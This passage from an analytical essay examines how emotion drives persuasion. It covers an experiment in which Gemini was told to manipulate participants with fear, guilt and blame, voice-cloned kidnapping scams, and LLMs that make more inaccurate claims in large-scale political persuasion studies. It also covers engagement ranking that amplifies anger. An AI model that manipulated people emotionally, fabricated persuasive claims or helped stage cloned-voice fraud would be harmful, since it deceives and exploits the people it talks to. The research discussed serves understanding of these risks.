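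The theory applies quite well to a conversation about policy. A smoker who is afraid of cancer can stop smoking, but a participant who is afraid of terrorism and hears that facial recognition would prevent it can only change a rating on a scale and perhaps sign a petition. Neither will lead to facial recognition unless a great many other people also support it and the government listens. The participant may find it easier to decide, correctly, that the chatbot is exaggerating, since the cue by definition involves exaggeration.

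Research on fear appeals makes it harder to believe that fear drove people away, though. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is a meta-analysis that statistically combined the results of experiments on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The experiments, done between 1962 and 2014, covered 248 groups and over 27,000 people, according to the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015). On average, fear appeals worked, with an effect a little above small (Cohen's d of about 0.3). Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, said they had found "no identifiable circumstances" in which the appeals backfired.

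If that is right, the lack of a remedy can explain why an appeal to fear has little effect, but it explains less convincingly why the appeal would make people less likely to agree. Advice on how to cope does help. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* cites three other meta-analyses that support this, and Albarracín recommended teaching people the skills they need to change instead of relying on fear alone. The success of concrete plans in the petition experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues fits her recommendation.

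The two bodies of research measure somewhat different things. Health campaigns usually warn of a real danger and try to change what people do about their own risks, while Gemini's appeals to fear concerned public policy and were, by definition, exaggerated or false. People who know something about a policy can spot an exaggeration and may then trust the rest of the argument less. In that case, the appeal would fail more because it lacked credibility than because it used fear, and an accurate but equally alarming warning might not have the same problem.

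Even in public health, it is unclear how much fear itself contributes to a message's effect. Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015) reports Albarracín's warning that the experiments mostly compared more frightening messages with less frightening ones, and not necessarily people who were afraid with people who were not. A more frightening message about lung cancer usually also gives more information about it. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, a meta-analysis of road safety experiments, cites psychologists who doubt that emotions cause behaviour directly. One theory is that fear mainly teaches people lessons for next time, as when a driver who has had a fright on a bend decides never to overtake there again. If that is right, a chatbot that frightens someone for ten minutes and then asks for money would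 gain little from the fear.

The remaining explanation is that Gemini may have turned to fear when its other arguments were failing. A person who accepts the first argument gives it no reason to do so, but one who rejects four in a row may get a warning about terrorists as the fifth and reject that too. Fear would then be associated with failure because failing led Gemini to use it. The same reasoning could explain why blame was associated with success. Someone who says early on that they have never trusted newspapers invites a reply attacking newspapers, and may have been easy to persuade from the start.

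This explanation fits the comparison between the two chatbots better than the others do. If fear and guilt put people off, the chatbot told to manipulate should have done worse in policy than the other one, because it used far more cues, and fear and guilt were among those it used most. But it did about as well. Blame and doubt might have offset the effect of fear, but it would be a coincidence if they offset it so closely.

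The researchers could check part of this in their existing transcripts, which would show whether appeals to fear tended to come before or after a participant's first objection. Because they told some simulated participants to resist the chatbot's advice and others to accept it, they could also see whether resistance makes Gemini more likely to use fear. A new experiment would be more conclusive. The researchers could tell one chatbot to use only fear, another only guilt and a third only blame, give a fourth no such instruction, and ask people afterwards how they felt.

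### From the laboratory to ordinary use

King describes the method as a way to measure manipulation "in the real world", but also cautions that behaviour in a controlled laboratory may not predict behaviour outside it. The caution seems more apt, because participants risked at most a few pounds, on funds and supplements that did not exist, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody could come to real harm. They also tested only single conversations between one person and a chatbot, and they list companionship, romance and mental health among the subjects that still need testing.

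Google DeepMind now uses these tests on its own models and has published the materials so others can repeat them. According to King, the company is also working out how to test conversations about deeply held personal beliefs without harming the participants. This is difficult because the people most open to such influence are also the ones an experiment could hurt. All the conversations in the study were typed, but the company plans to study audio, video and images next. With sound, a chatbot could frighten people by its tone of voice as well as its words.

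## Cloned voices that imitate a relative in danger

In a family-emergency scam, fraudsters frighten the victim with a phone call from what sounds like a child or grandchild who has had an accident or is under arrest and needs money at once. Often a second person then takes over, posing as a lawyer, a police officer or a kidnapper, and explains how to pay and why nobody else must know. KRCU's *Consumer Handbook* (2026), a radio column with advice from the Better Business Bureau, describes this as an old scam made more realistic by voice cloning, which uses AI to imitate a particular person's voice.

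*Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes how a man called Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, from an unknown number one morning in May 2026 and claimed a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter. He played a voice that cried, said it loved her and was scared, then cut off. The man asked whether anyone was with her, forbade her to speak and ordered her to get dressed and go out. She followed his instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico from several places. He finally told her she would find her daughter at a grocery store. When she didn't, she called her daughter, who had been at work the whole time.

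Del Mastro told ABC7 News that she heard "my daughter's voice having an absolute panic attack". She may be right that the voice was cloned, but a sobbing stranger can also sound much like a person's own child, and fraudsters used human actors before voice cloning was available.

### Fear with one way out

The call meets Aristotle's conditions for fear almost perfectly. The harm is near, since it has already begun, and it comes from a man who seems to have both the power and the will to do worse. The person threatened is also so close to the hearer that the call arouses little pity. A mother who hears her daughter scream is probably terrified rather than sorry for her.

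Fear depends on some hope of escape, and the kidnapper also supplies that hope before his victim has begun to think about what she can do. He tells her she can save her daughter by sending money immediately. Many families can wire a few thousand dollars, whereas Gemini's warnings about public policy offered people no remedy they could manage alone. The deadline keeps the victim from looking for a cheaper remedy, such as a phone call.

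A speaker in court must show that he is honest, that the harm is real and that it concerns his hearers, and then make them picture it. The volunteer in the eviction case needs several sentences about a broken hip and half-packed boxes before a neighbour feels anything. A daughter's voice achieves most of this in about a second, because her mother recognises it, trusts her and can hear the distress. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher at the University of Cincinnati, told Arshad that people drop their defences when a voice's timbre resembles that of someone they know. The voice is also harder to doubt than the invented survivors on Reddit, because a mother who doubts it may think she is risking her daughter's life if she is wrong.

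It's less clear that fear makes people pay. Even a calm person would send $5,400 if she believed that a cartel was holding her daughter. Victims therefore pay largely because they believe something false, and the voice is their evidence for it. Fear may matter more in the hours afterwards, by keeping the victim from calling her daughter and discovering the fraud. But she also has a reason not to call, because a kidnapper who has forbidden her to speak might punish her daughter for it.

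A 2024 fraud in Hong Kong suggests that familiar faces and voices can persuade people to send money even without frightening them. A finance worker at the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25.6 million after a video call with faked versions of his chief financial officer and other colleagues. According to Arshad, he had suspected a phishing attempt but set his doubts aside because he recognised the people on the call. He also believed he was following his employer's orders, and spending an employer's money is easier than emptying one's own account.

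### How well people recognise a clone

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested clones of 220 Americans' voices on 604 listeners. About half of the listeners heard pairs of clips, with different words in each clip, and judged whether the same person was speaking. They were not told that some of the voices were synthetic. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the typical listener judged them to be the same person 83% of the time, compared with 100% for two real clips of one person and 11% for two different people with similar voices.

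The other listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so they could hear some difference. A parent with the same accuracy would miss many clones and would sometimes hang up on a real child in trouble.

These listeners were judging strangers' voices. A mother who has heard her daughter's voice for decades might do better, although she has probably seldom heard it in a panic. The clips averaged about five seconds, and people judged the longer ones more accurately, which gives a fraudster a reason to play a short cry and cut it off. The listeners were also calm and undistracted. Cloning has improved since 2024, and one deepfake researcher whom Arshad cites now considers cloned voices indistinguishable from real ones.

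In a newer and much smaller experiment, *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 16 clips of scam-call openings to 22 people. Human speakers read half of the clips and AI voices read the other half. Both used the same scripts about bank fraud, unpaid tax, a lottery and a prize, read either calmly or urgently. The listeners were right only 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Most of them mistook six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI.

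The study had only 22 listeners and two human readers, so the exact percentage means little, but the listeners' reasons are more useful. They judged whether a voice was human by its pauses, filler words such as "um" and emotion, all of which the AI voices had. If people treat emotion in a voice as a sign that it is human, a crying clone should arouse less suspicion than a calm one. Bhatti and colleagues used stock voices rather than copies of anyone the listeners knew, so they could not test this with a relative's voice.

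### Whether strong emotion makes people easier to cheat

The best-known experiment on emotion and fraud used a game rather than voices. In *Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults*, Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues (2017) had 116 people aged 65 to 85 and 115 aged 30 to 40 play a reaction-time game for money. The researchers rigged it in three ways. Some players lost a large sum early and then gradually won, to the sound of clapping or a cash register. Others won first and then gradually lost, to booing and buzzers. The rest played for very small sums in silence.

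After each of the game's eight rounds, the players spent 30 seconds looking at an advertisement that the Federal Trade Commission had found misleading, such as one for a car product that supposedly saved a lot of fuel. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they believed the advertisement and how likely they were to buy the product.

Excited and upset players were both more willing to buy than calm ones, but they did not find the advertisements any more believable. Of the five links, emotion affected the intention to act but not the judgement. If the same happens on the phone, a fraudster would not need a perfect imitation of the voice, because a parent might send the money while still half doubting the call.

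The evidence for this is fairly weak, however. The main analysis covers only the people who reacted as the researchers intended, about 60% of the total, and the effect was weaker in the rest. Kircanski and colleagues had set the threshold in advance, but people who get upset easily over a rigged game may also buy more readily, and leaving out everyone else loses some of the protection of random assignment. Saying that one would buy a car product is also very different from wiring money to Mexico.

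It also isn't clear that the negative emotion was fear. Stanford News' *Financial fraud targeting older adults often involves appeals to emotions* describes it as anger, which seems to fit, since participants were losing money while a machine booed at them. Kircanski and colleagues note that an earlier study found that anger made people more optimistic about risks and readier to take them, while fear did the opposite. Fear may therefore make people harder to cheat with a dubious investment, where the cautious choice is to keep their money, but it may not protect them in a supposed kidnapping, where paying looks like the cautious choice.

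*Psychological Processes of Telecommunications Fraud* compared students who had been victims of such fraud with students who had not. The victims were consistently more gullible and less inclined to seek the truth, but their difficulties in managing emotions did not independently explain why they had been deceived. Because the students answered after the event, the fraud may have changed how they saw themselves, so the comparison can't settle whether these traits made them vulnerable.

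The experiment with the rigged game found no detectable difference in how emotion affected the two age groups, which counts against the belief that only old people fall for such scams. *Age differences in trust and fraud* (Yang, Zhang and Yu, 2024) reports that researchers have not agreed on whether older people are more vulnerable to fraud in general.

### Fear and a cloned voice together

*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the whole call. In the study, 4,100 American adults listened to or read one of several scam calls, with human or AI voices, and were asked whether they would do what the caller wanted. Across five kinds of scam, 16.5% said they would or might. For the scam involving a relative in distress, the figure was as high as 36%.

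The odds of compliance were about five times higher for a call in a sister's cloned voice than for a call about a credit card. But the two calls differed in the voice, the story, the request and the relationship, so the gap can't be attributed to fear or to cloning. When a human stranger, speaking in an ordinary voice, appealed to pity and asked for a donation, 32.6% of people would or might have given, nearly as many as for the cloned sister.

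Nearly every listener heard a stranger and had to imagine that she was their sister, which leaves out the familiar voice that makes these calls convincing. People are also poor at predicting what they would do in a panic, and those who said they "might" comply could have been very hesitant. Heiding and colleagues found that the caller's persuasiveness was the best predictor of compliance, but someone who is inclined to pay will naturally rate the caller as persuasive.

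No published experiment seems to have combined a frightening message with a clone of a voice the listener knows, presumably because an ethics committee would be very unlikely to approve a staged kidnapping. A milder experiment might be possible, in which pairs of friends agree to take part in a study of phone calls. Some weeks later, one of each pair would get a call asking for a small sum, either to help with a lost wallet or to pay for a routine errand. The caller would have either the friend's cloned voice or a stranger's. The researchers could then count how many people called the friend back before sending the money. That would show how much the voice and the worry each affect whether people check, at least when the worry is small.

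Heiding and colleagues argue that the main danger at present is that AI makes scam calls cheaper, not that it makes them more persuasive. They estimate that scam calls made by people on American wages would lose money, while calls made by several AI voice systems would make a profit. A fraudster with a cheap system can therefore make money even if most of his calls fail.

### What the official figures count

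The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 22,364 AI-related complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, with losses of about $893 million. They accounted for 2% of all complaints the center received that year and 4% of the $20.9 billion in total losses. People over 60 lost $352 million of the AI-related total, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans.

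Calls from supposed relatives account for well under 1% of the AI total. The trade news site PPC Land reports that the FBI put claimed losses from such "distress scams" at just over $5 million, roughly 900 times what Del Mastro lost.

The true number could be much higher. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* explains that a complaint counts as AI-related when it contains a reference to AI, so the figure depends on what victims suspected. Someone who heard a crying voice on a bad line has no recording and cannot tell a clone from an actress. The count misses victims who never think of AI and wrongly includes those who blame AI for a human impersonator. As news reports about cloning spread, more victims will probably mention it, which would raise the figure even if the number of cloned calls stayed the same.

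Many victims also never report the scam to the FBI. In a survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, which Arshad cites, an estimated 15 million American adults lost about $68 billion to scams in 2025, over three times the losses in the FBI's report. The survey attributes 12% of the scams to AI or deepfakes, but that figure also depends on what victims noticed. The official figures can show that people report such calls and lose money, but not how common cloned voices are or whether scammers get more money with a clone than with an actor.

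### Calling back and the family word

The standard advice is to hang up and ring the relative on their usual number. If the relative answers and is safe, the victim learns that the emergency is false and her fear subsides. This works however good the clone is, but the victim has to do it while she believes that disobeying the caller could be fatal. KRCU adds that someone else can make the call. This is probably the most useful detail in the advice, since another person in the room may be less frightened. Del Mastro's caller seems to have understood this when he asked whether anyone was with her.

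Families can also agree on a secret word, as both KRCU and Hyun recommend. They then no longer have to rely on the voice to identify the caller, so a cloned voice may still frighten the hearer but should no longer convince her. This only works if she can ask the caller for the word. A scammer who plays a few seconds of sobbing and then takes back the phone prevents her from asking, and a daughter in real trouble might forget the word. KRCU's column sensibly treats a missing word as a reason to call back rather than as proof of fraud.

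Another piece of advice is to pause before acting. Kircanski and colleagues similarly suggest teaching people to put off financial decisions until they are calm. A pause keeps people from acting immediately on their judgement. This would work well for a purchase, but it is much harder for a parent who believes a kidnapper is on the line. The fraudster only needs the victim to believe the story until the money is sent, because a wire transfer is hard to recover.

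KRCU's column also recommends asking whether the message really sounds like the person. The listening experiments suggest that this is poor advice, because a good clone will usually sound like the person, and a listener who has checked the voice by ear may become more confident that it is real.

Companies that sell cloning software could prevent some of these calls. According to Arshad, four of the six popular products that Consumer Reports assessed in March 2025 had no technical way to confirm that the speaker had consented. Users only had to tick a box stating that they had the right to copy the voice.

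## Political conversations in which facts persuade more than stories

Someone who discusses taxes or immigration with a chatbot has time to weigh evidence and no loved one in danger, unlike a mother who thinks a kidnapper is on the line. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied such political conversations on a very large scale in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. The chatbots changed opinions most when the researchers told them to supply facts, which is why AI systems later relied on information in the contest with canvassers and debaters.

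Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults took part in three studies. Most of them talked to one of 19 LLMs, which ranged from small open models to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. The LLM argued for a fixed position on one of 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement with it on a 100-point scale before and after. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

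Each LLM received one of eight instructions, chosen at random:

| Instruction | What the LLM had to do | Opinion change, compared with the plain instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Be as persuasive as possible | (8.3 points more than the control group) |
| Information | Present many facts and much evidence | 2.3 points more |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a compelling narrative | At most 1.4 points more |
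| Norms | Show that other people agree | At most 1.4 points more |
| Debate | Use rhetorical devices from debates in Parliament | At most 1.4 points more |
| Mixed | Choose freely among the other methods | At most 1.4 points more |
| Moral reframing | Connect the position to the person's own moral values | Less than plain |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views before arguing | Less than plain |

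The second-best instruction beat the plain one by 1.4 points, so storytelling beat it by at most 1.4 points. Information therefore beat storytelling by at least 0.9 points. The sample was large enough to make this lead reliable, but the lead is small compared with the total effect. An LLM with no prescribed method achieved nearly four fifths of the effect of the information instruction.

The researchers also had an LLM count the checkable claims in each conversation. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 under the information instruction and fewer than 10 under the others. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness among all the conditions the researchers tested.

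They randomised the instructions but not the number of claims. An LLM told to present evidence may also write at greater length or sound more certain. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, cite evidence that prompts for different persuasive styles produce replies of very different lengths. The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion across the instructions is also imprecise, with a best estimate of 0.76 and a plausible range of 0.05 to 0.99.

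### One claim about hospital waits, told two ways

Suppose a chatbot argues that a county hospital needs two more operating theatres because people wait too long for new hips and knees. Under the information instruction, it might write something like this, with invented figures:

"In this county, 4,100 people are waiting for a new hip or knee. The typical wait has grown from 15 weeks to 38 in six years, and one patient in six has waited more than a year. Two more theatres would allow 1,300 more operations a year, at a cost of £5 million."

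Under the storytelling instruction, it might write:

"Joan Pickering is 72 and has waited fourteen months for a new hip. She sleeps in an armchair because she can't manage the stairs. In March the hospital cancelled her operation when she was already in her gown, because no theatre was free."

To be persuaded by the figures, a reader has to believe that the numbers are right and that a shortage of theatres, rather than of surgeons or beds, causes the delay, but doesn't have to feel anything in particular. The story appeals to pity and meets Aristotle's conditions for it well. Joan did nothing to deserve her pain, most readers expect to grow old, and the gown helps them picture her disappointment.

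But the story supports the argument only if Joan exists, her wait is typical, and operating theatres are regularly unavailable, not just on one morning. It offers no evidence for any of this. An opponent who shows that most patients wait ten weeks has answered the argument for new theatres, although Joan deserves as much pity as before.

A program that counts checkable claims would find about five in the first version and perhaps one or two in the second, because a fact-checker couldn't look up details such as where Joan sleeps. If each claim really added 0.3 points, the version with figures would be more persuasive by about a point, roughly the difference that Hackenburg and colleagues found.

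### Facts that nobody has time to check

In these experiments, "facts" are claims that someone could check, whether or not they are true. An LLM with access to web search rated 81% of the 466,769 claims as more accurate than inaccurate. Two professional fact-checkers rated 198 of the messages, and their scores mostly agreed with the LLM's, although all of those messages came from an older version of GPT-4o.

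Accuracy fell when the most persuasive models received the most persuasive instruction, the information instruction. With it, 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the shares were 56% and 70% in one study and 72% and 82% in another. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o also changed opinions by 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, but its claims were accurate less often, by 12.5 points. In the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be the most persuasive, the LLMs changed opinions by 15.9 points. They made 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of under six claims, 16% of them inaccurate.

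The evidence suggests that false claims were not what made the models persuasive, even though an LLM can invent a more striking figure than the true one. Conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive once Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for the total number of claims. They also told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make information up, and it persuaded no better than it did with the ordinary information instruction. This test is weak, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The likeliest explanation for the false claims is that a model runs out of true facts when it has to produce so many.

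The success of information therefore does not show that people were persuaded rationally. At 25 claims in nine minutes, a participant would have about 20 seconds for each, including the time to read it and reply. Many people may simply take a large amount of evidence as a sign of a good case. Petty and Cacioppo called this kind of shortcut peripheral, although this one does not involve emotion.

Trust in the speaker may matter too. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics, and it was less persuasive to those who had reason to think it politically biased. If people accept a chatbot's figures partly because they regard it as a neutral reference work, its advantage comes partly from what Aristotle called the speaker's character. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods,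 can sway voters*, Jillian Fisher of the University of Washington says it is still unclear why facts make chatbots, but not humans, more persuasive.

### Taking the facts away

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested how persuasive LLMs are without facts. Shortly before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland in 2024 and 2025, LLMs talked to voters for three rounds and argued for one of two leading candidates. The usual prompt told the LLM to be positive, respectful and fact-based, but some voters in Canada and Poland talked to an LLM that was told not to use facts. According to Science in Poland, this reduced the persuasive effect by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland.

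The results for voting intentions are less uniform. When the LLM argued for Pierre Poilievre, the share of Canadians who said they would vote for him rose by 7.2 percentage points if it used facts and by 2.5 points if it did not. For Mark Carney and the two Polish candidates, Lin and colleagues detected no difference between the versions with and without facts.

The prompt barred the LLM from using "rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations" as well as facts, so it lost its arguments too. The prompt called for analogies and metaphors instead, but not for pity, fear or anger, so this was not a contest between reason and emotion. One reply compared Carney to a captain steering through rough water and then to a gardener. Another praised Poilievre's determination and mentioned hope. A voter who had written about the cost of living would have learned nothing from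 either reply and had little reason to feel anything.

The experiment shows that a conversation without evidence or reasoning persuades poorly. To test whether emotion can replace facts, the researchers would have needed a third LLM that told voters about a family who had lost their home.

Another comparison in the Polish experiment bears a little more directly on stories. Some voters talked to an LLM with a plainer prompt. It used much the same methods as the LLM with the usual prompt, except for storytelling, which the usual prompt encouraged. The researchers detected no difference between the two prompts in their effect on vote choice. The plainer prompt had a weaker effect on intention to vote among Rafał Trzaskowski's supporters and a stronger one among Karol Nawrocki's, so the results don't suggest that stories consistently help.

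LLMs become less accurate when they pile up evidence, but forbidding them to use facts did not make them more truthful. In Canada, statements by the version forbidden to use facts scored about five points lower for accuracy on a 100-point scale, and in Poland there was no detectable difference.

### Emotional words in persuasive text

Other researchers have found plenty of emotional language in what LLMs write when they try to persuade. For *Mind What You Ask For*, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2025) asked twelve LLMs to change someone's mind on subjects such as abortion, the death penalty and climate change. They requested emotional arguments in one prompt, rational arguments in another, and arguments of no specified kind in a third. A program then calculated what percentage of the words in each reply belonged to categories such as anxiety, sadness or insight.

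The emotional prompt produced the most words about anxiety and sadness, but the highest average for anxiety was 0.46%, or less than one word in 200. Replies to the rational prompt, however, contained more angry words than replies to the emotional one, and for most models the prompt that asked only for arguments produced the most angry words. The emotional replies also scored higher than the rational ones on nearly every supposed sign of rational persuasion, such as words about thinking and insight.

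These results are hard to interpret because a word count cannot distinguish a text that arouses an emotion from one that mentions it. An argument about the death penalty that cites the number of hate crimes contains the word "hate", but it may leave its reader calm. Joan Pickering's story contains no emotion words, so a word count would miss any emotion it arouses.

More importantly, the study did not test the replies on anyone, so they are evidence about only the first of the five links. An LLM may make emotional appeals because it learned from the writing of human campaigners who make them, whether or not such appeals persuade people.

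Four researchers read 517 of the study's replies and looked for six common principles of influence. The most frequent was social proof, the suggestion that many other people already agree, which appeared in 59% of them. In the British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested nearly the same method with their norms instruction and found it less effective than information, so the method LLMs used most often was not the one that worked best.

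Tests with readers also give little evidence that emotional language helps persuade. Marusich and colleagues cite two studies, including *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025), as evidence that emotional messages by LLMs seem to persuade less than logical ones. Gemini's appeals to fear and guilt were also associated with less change in belief, although its attacks on out-groups were associated with more.

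### How LLMs compare with human persuaders

*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference in persuasiveness of 0.02 in favour of LLMs, which is indistinguishable from zero (measured as Hedges' g, a version of Cohen's d corrected for small samples). In the studies reviewed, messages by humans were typically more vivid and personally engaging than those by LLMs, so they might have been expected to persuade better if emotion were the main route to persuasion.

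Results varied widely between the studies behind this average. The model, the subject and the format (conversation or single message) together explained 82% of the variation, but that figure is based on only twelve estimates and could easily change. Five of the twelve came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven from single messages. Two measured only how effective readers thought a message was. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a broader meta-analysis of 121 experiments, which also found AI and human communicators equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, but found AI worse at changing intentions.

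Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies on 22 May 2025, so the tie they found between LLMs and humans describes older systems. Since then, AI systems have been more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters in typed conversations, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). A tie therefore no longer describes the best LLMs when they can write as much as they like.

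Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear gain from interaction, but its experiments were much smaller. In an experiment with 835 Americans, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) found that short texts by GPT-4 changed opinions no more than neutral texts did. A much smaller model did better after training on persuasive arguments.

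### Whether stories had a fair chance

Storytelling may have lost because LLMs tell stories badly. Hackenburg and colleagues told the LLMs to use personal experiences, which LLMs don't have, so the models had to invent some or borrow someone else's. A good canvasser with a sick parent would have had better material. The meta-analysis includes a study that compared health stories by GPT-4 with stories by humans, and GPT-4 did not outperform the human writers. Hackenburg and colleagues measured what happens when an LLM is told to tell stories, so their result is better evidence about LLMs than about stories in general.

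One of their results counts against this explanation. They trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change a person's mind, then had it choose the best of at least twelve possible replies at each turn. They did not tell it to prefer facts. With open models, its choices raised persuasion by 2.3 points and also contained more checkable claims. If moving replies had been the ones that changed minds, it could have learned to choose those. But an LLM wrote all the replies it chose from, so they may never have included a really good story.

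Facts can also frighten or anger people without a story. A 68-year-old with a bad knee may find "one patient in six has waited more than a year" more alarming than anything about Joan. If the list added that the hospital's managers had received a bonus for meeting their targets, this additional checkable claim would arouse indignation. Hackenburg and colleagues counted claims and measured opinions, but they have little data on how the claims made people feel and did not analyze it. Some of the effect they attribute to information may therefore have come from fear or anger. An experimenter could test this by keeping the number of claims constant, varying how alarming they are, and asking people afterwards how worried they felt.

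Another doubt is that the participants were paid to discuss an issue a computer had picked for them. Calm people with nothing at stake may respond to figures better than an angry crowd would. The election experiments partly address this, because voters choosing a president or prime minister within weeks have a real stake, and the LLMs still did better with facts. The British participants weren't indifferent either, since they could have stopped after two turns and still been paid, but continued for seven on average. But as far as anyone knows, none of them was frightened or angry when the conversation began. Nature Asia (2025) also points out that the voters knew the AI would try to persuade them, which may have put them on guard against emotional appeals in particular.

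All of these comparisons concern opinions or stated intentions. In the petition experiment, where facts about the issue won the fewest signatures, Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that the AI's effects on attitudes were correlated with its effects on behaviour. So although information seems to be the best way for a chatbot to win agreement, it may not be the best way to get people to act.

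## Anger at opponents in social media feeds and engagement-tuned text

The chatbots in the political experiments wrote their own arguments, but on social media people write most of the posts and an AI system chooses which ones each user sees first. If the system keeps choosing posts that make users angry at the other political party, the effect may be much like that of an emotional appeal, even though nobody at the company asked the system to provoke anger.

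### How replies turn into anger

Users of X, formerly Twitter, write about 400 million posts a day and read only a few hundred each, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025). The platform's software removes clearly illegal material, selects candidate posts for each user, ranks them and adds advertisements. The company earns money from the advertisements, so it wants to entertain users and keep them on the platform. It can't observe entertainment directly, so it ranks posts by actions it can record, such as likes and replies.

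In April 2023, Twitter's ranking relied on predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including reposting, replying and staying on a post for at least two minutes. A program trained on past behaviour estimates how likely the user is to do each. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. X, formerly Twitter, gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

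Suppose two people post about the eviction of Ana Reyes. One thanks the neighbours who carried her boxes, and the program predicts that 5% of users will like the post and 0.2% will reply. The other blames everyone who votes for the opposing party, and the predictions are 3% and 1%. With a weight of 1 for likes and 27 for replies, the scores are:

- Grateful post: 0.05 + 27 × 0.002 = 0.104
- Angry post: 0.03 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.30

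An angry post can rank above one with more likes if it draws more replies, even though the ranking calculation doesn't include anger. Many of those replies may come from people who find the post disgusting, but all replies count the same regardless of their content. The program is then trained on those replies, and people who want attention learn to write similar posts.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found some support for this account. They collected the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024 and used an LLM to label the values each post expressed, such as tradition or caring. The accounts people followed tended to express values that users said they held, with an average correlation of 0.30. The posts that X's ranking moved up tended to go against those values (−0.15), more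 so for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). Users' likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies matched much less, and Democrats replied slightly more often to posts that clashed with their values.

The researchers suspect a loop in which people reply to posts they object to and then see more of them, but they have not tested this causally. They also have little evidence about replies. They labelled 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, which would include only about 65 replies if the proportion were the same as in their data generally (6.8%). Someone who replies to a post they object to may also be calmly correcting a mistake.

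### What Twitter's ranking selected

Older research found that posts about political opponents get more engagement, but *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021) describes its results as correlational. People who follow angry accounts will see angry posts under any ranking, so to find out what the ranking adds, a researcher has to compare the ranked feed with a feed from the same person's chosen accounts.

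*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranking with a chronological feed for 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each person and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read all the tweets in random order and rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy each tweet's author seemed and how the tweet made them feel. They also answered whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

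The tweets chosen by the ranking expressed more anger than the latest tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and made readers angrier (by 0.27). Among political tweets, the differences were 0.75 and 0.37. Sadness and anxiety also rose, but less. Political tweets chosen by the ranking were more hostile to one side or the other, and after reading them people felt worse about their political opponents (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own side.

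The ranking therefore showed people more anger than they had chosen by following accounts, and readers felt some of it. This is good evidence for the first two of the five links from message to lasting change, and some evidence for the third. Readers' own anger rose only about half as much as the anger they saw in the tweets. Their anger may also have had a different target, since someone who reads an insult to their own party may be angry at the person who wrote it.

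Participants rated twenty tweets one at a time, which is unlike scrolling past them, and reported how they felt right after each one. Milli and colleagues point out that these changes in feeling may not last.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that changed what people saw in their own X feeds. The journal Science published the study in 2025 under a different title. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American X users who identified as Democrats or Republicans installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feed as it loaded. An LLM scored every political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The researchers counted a post as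 hostile if it expressed at least four of these.

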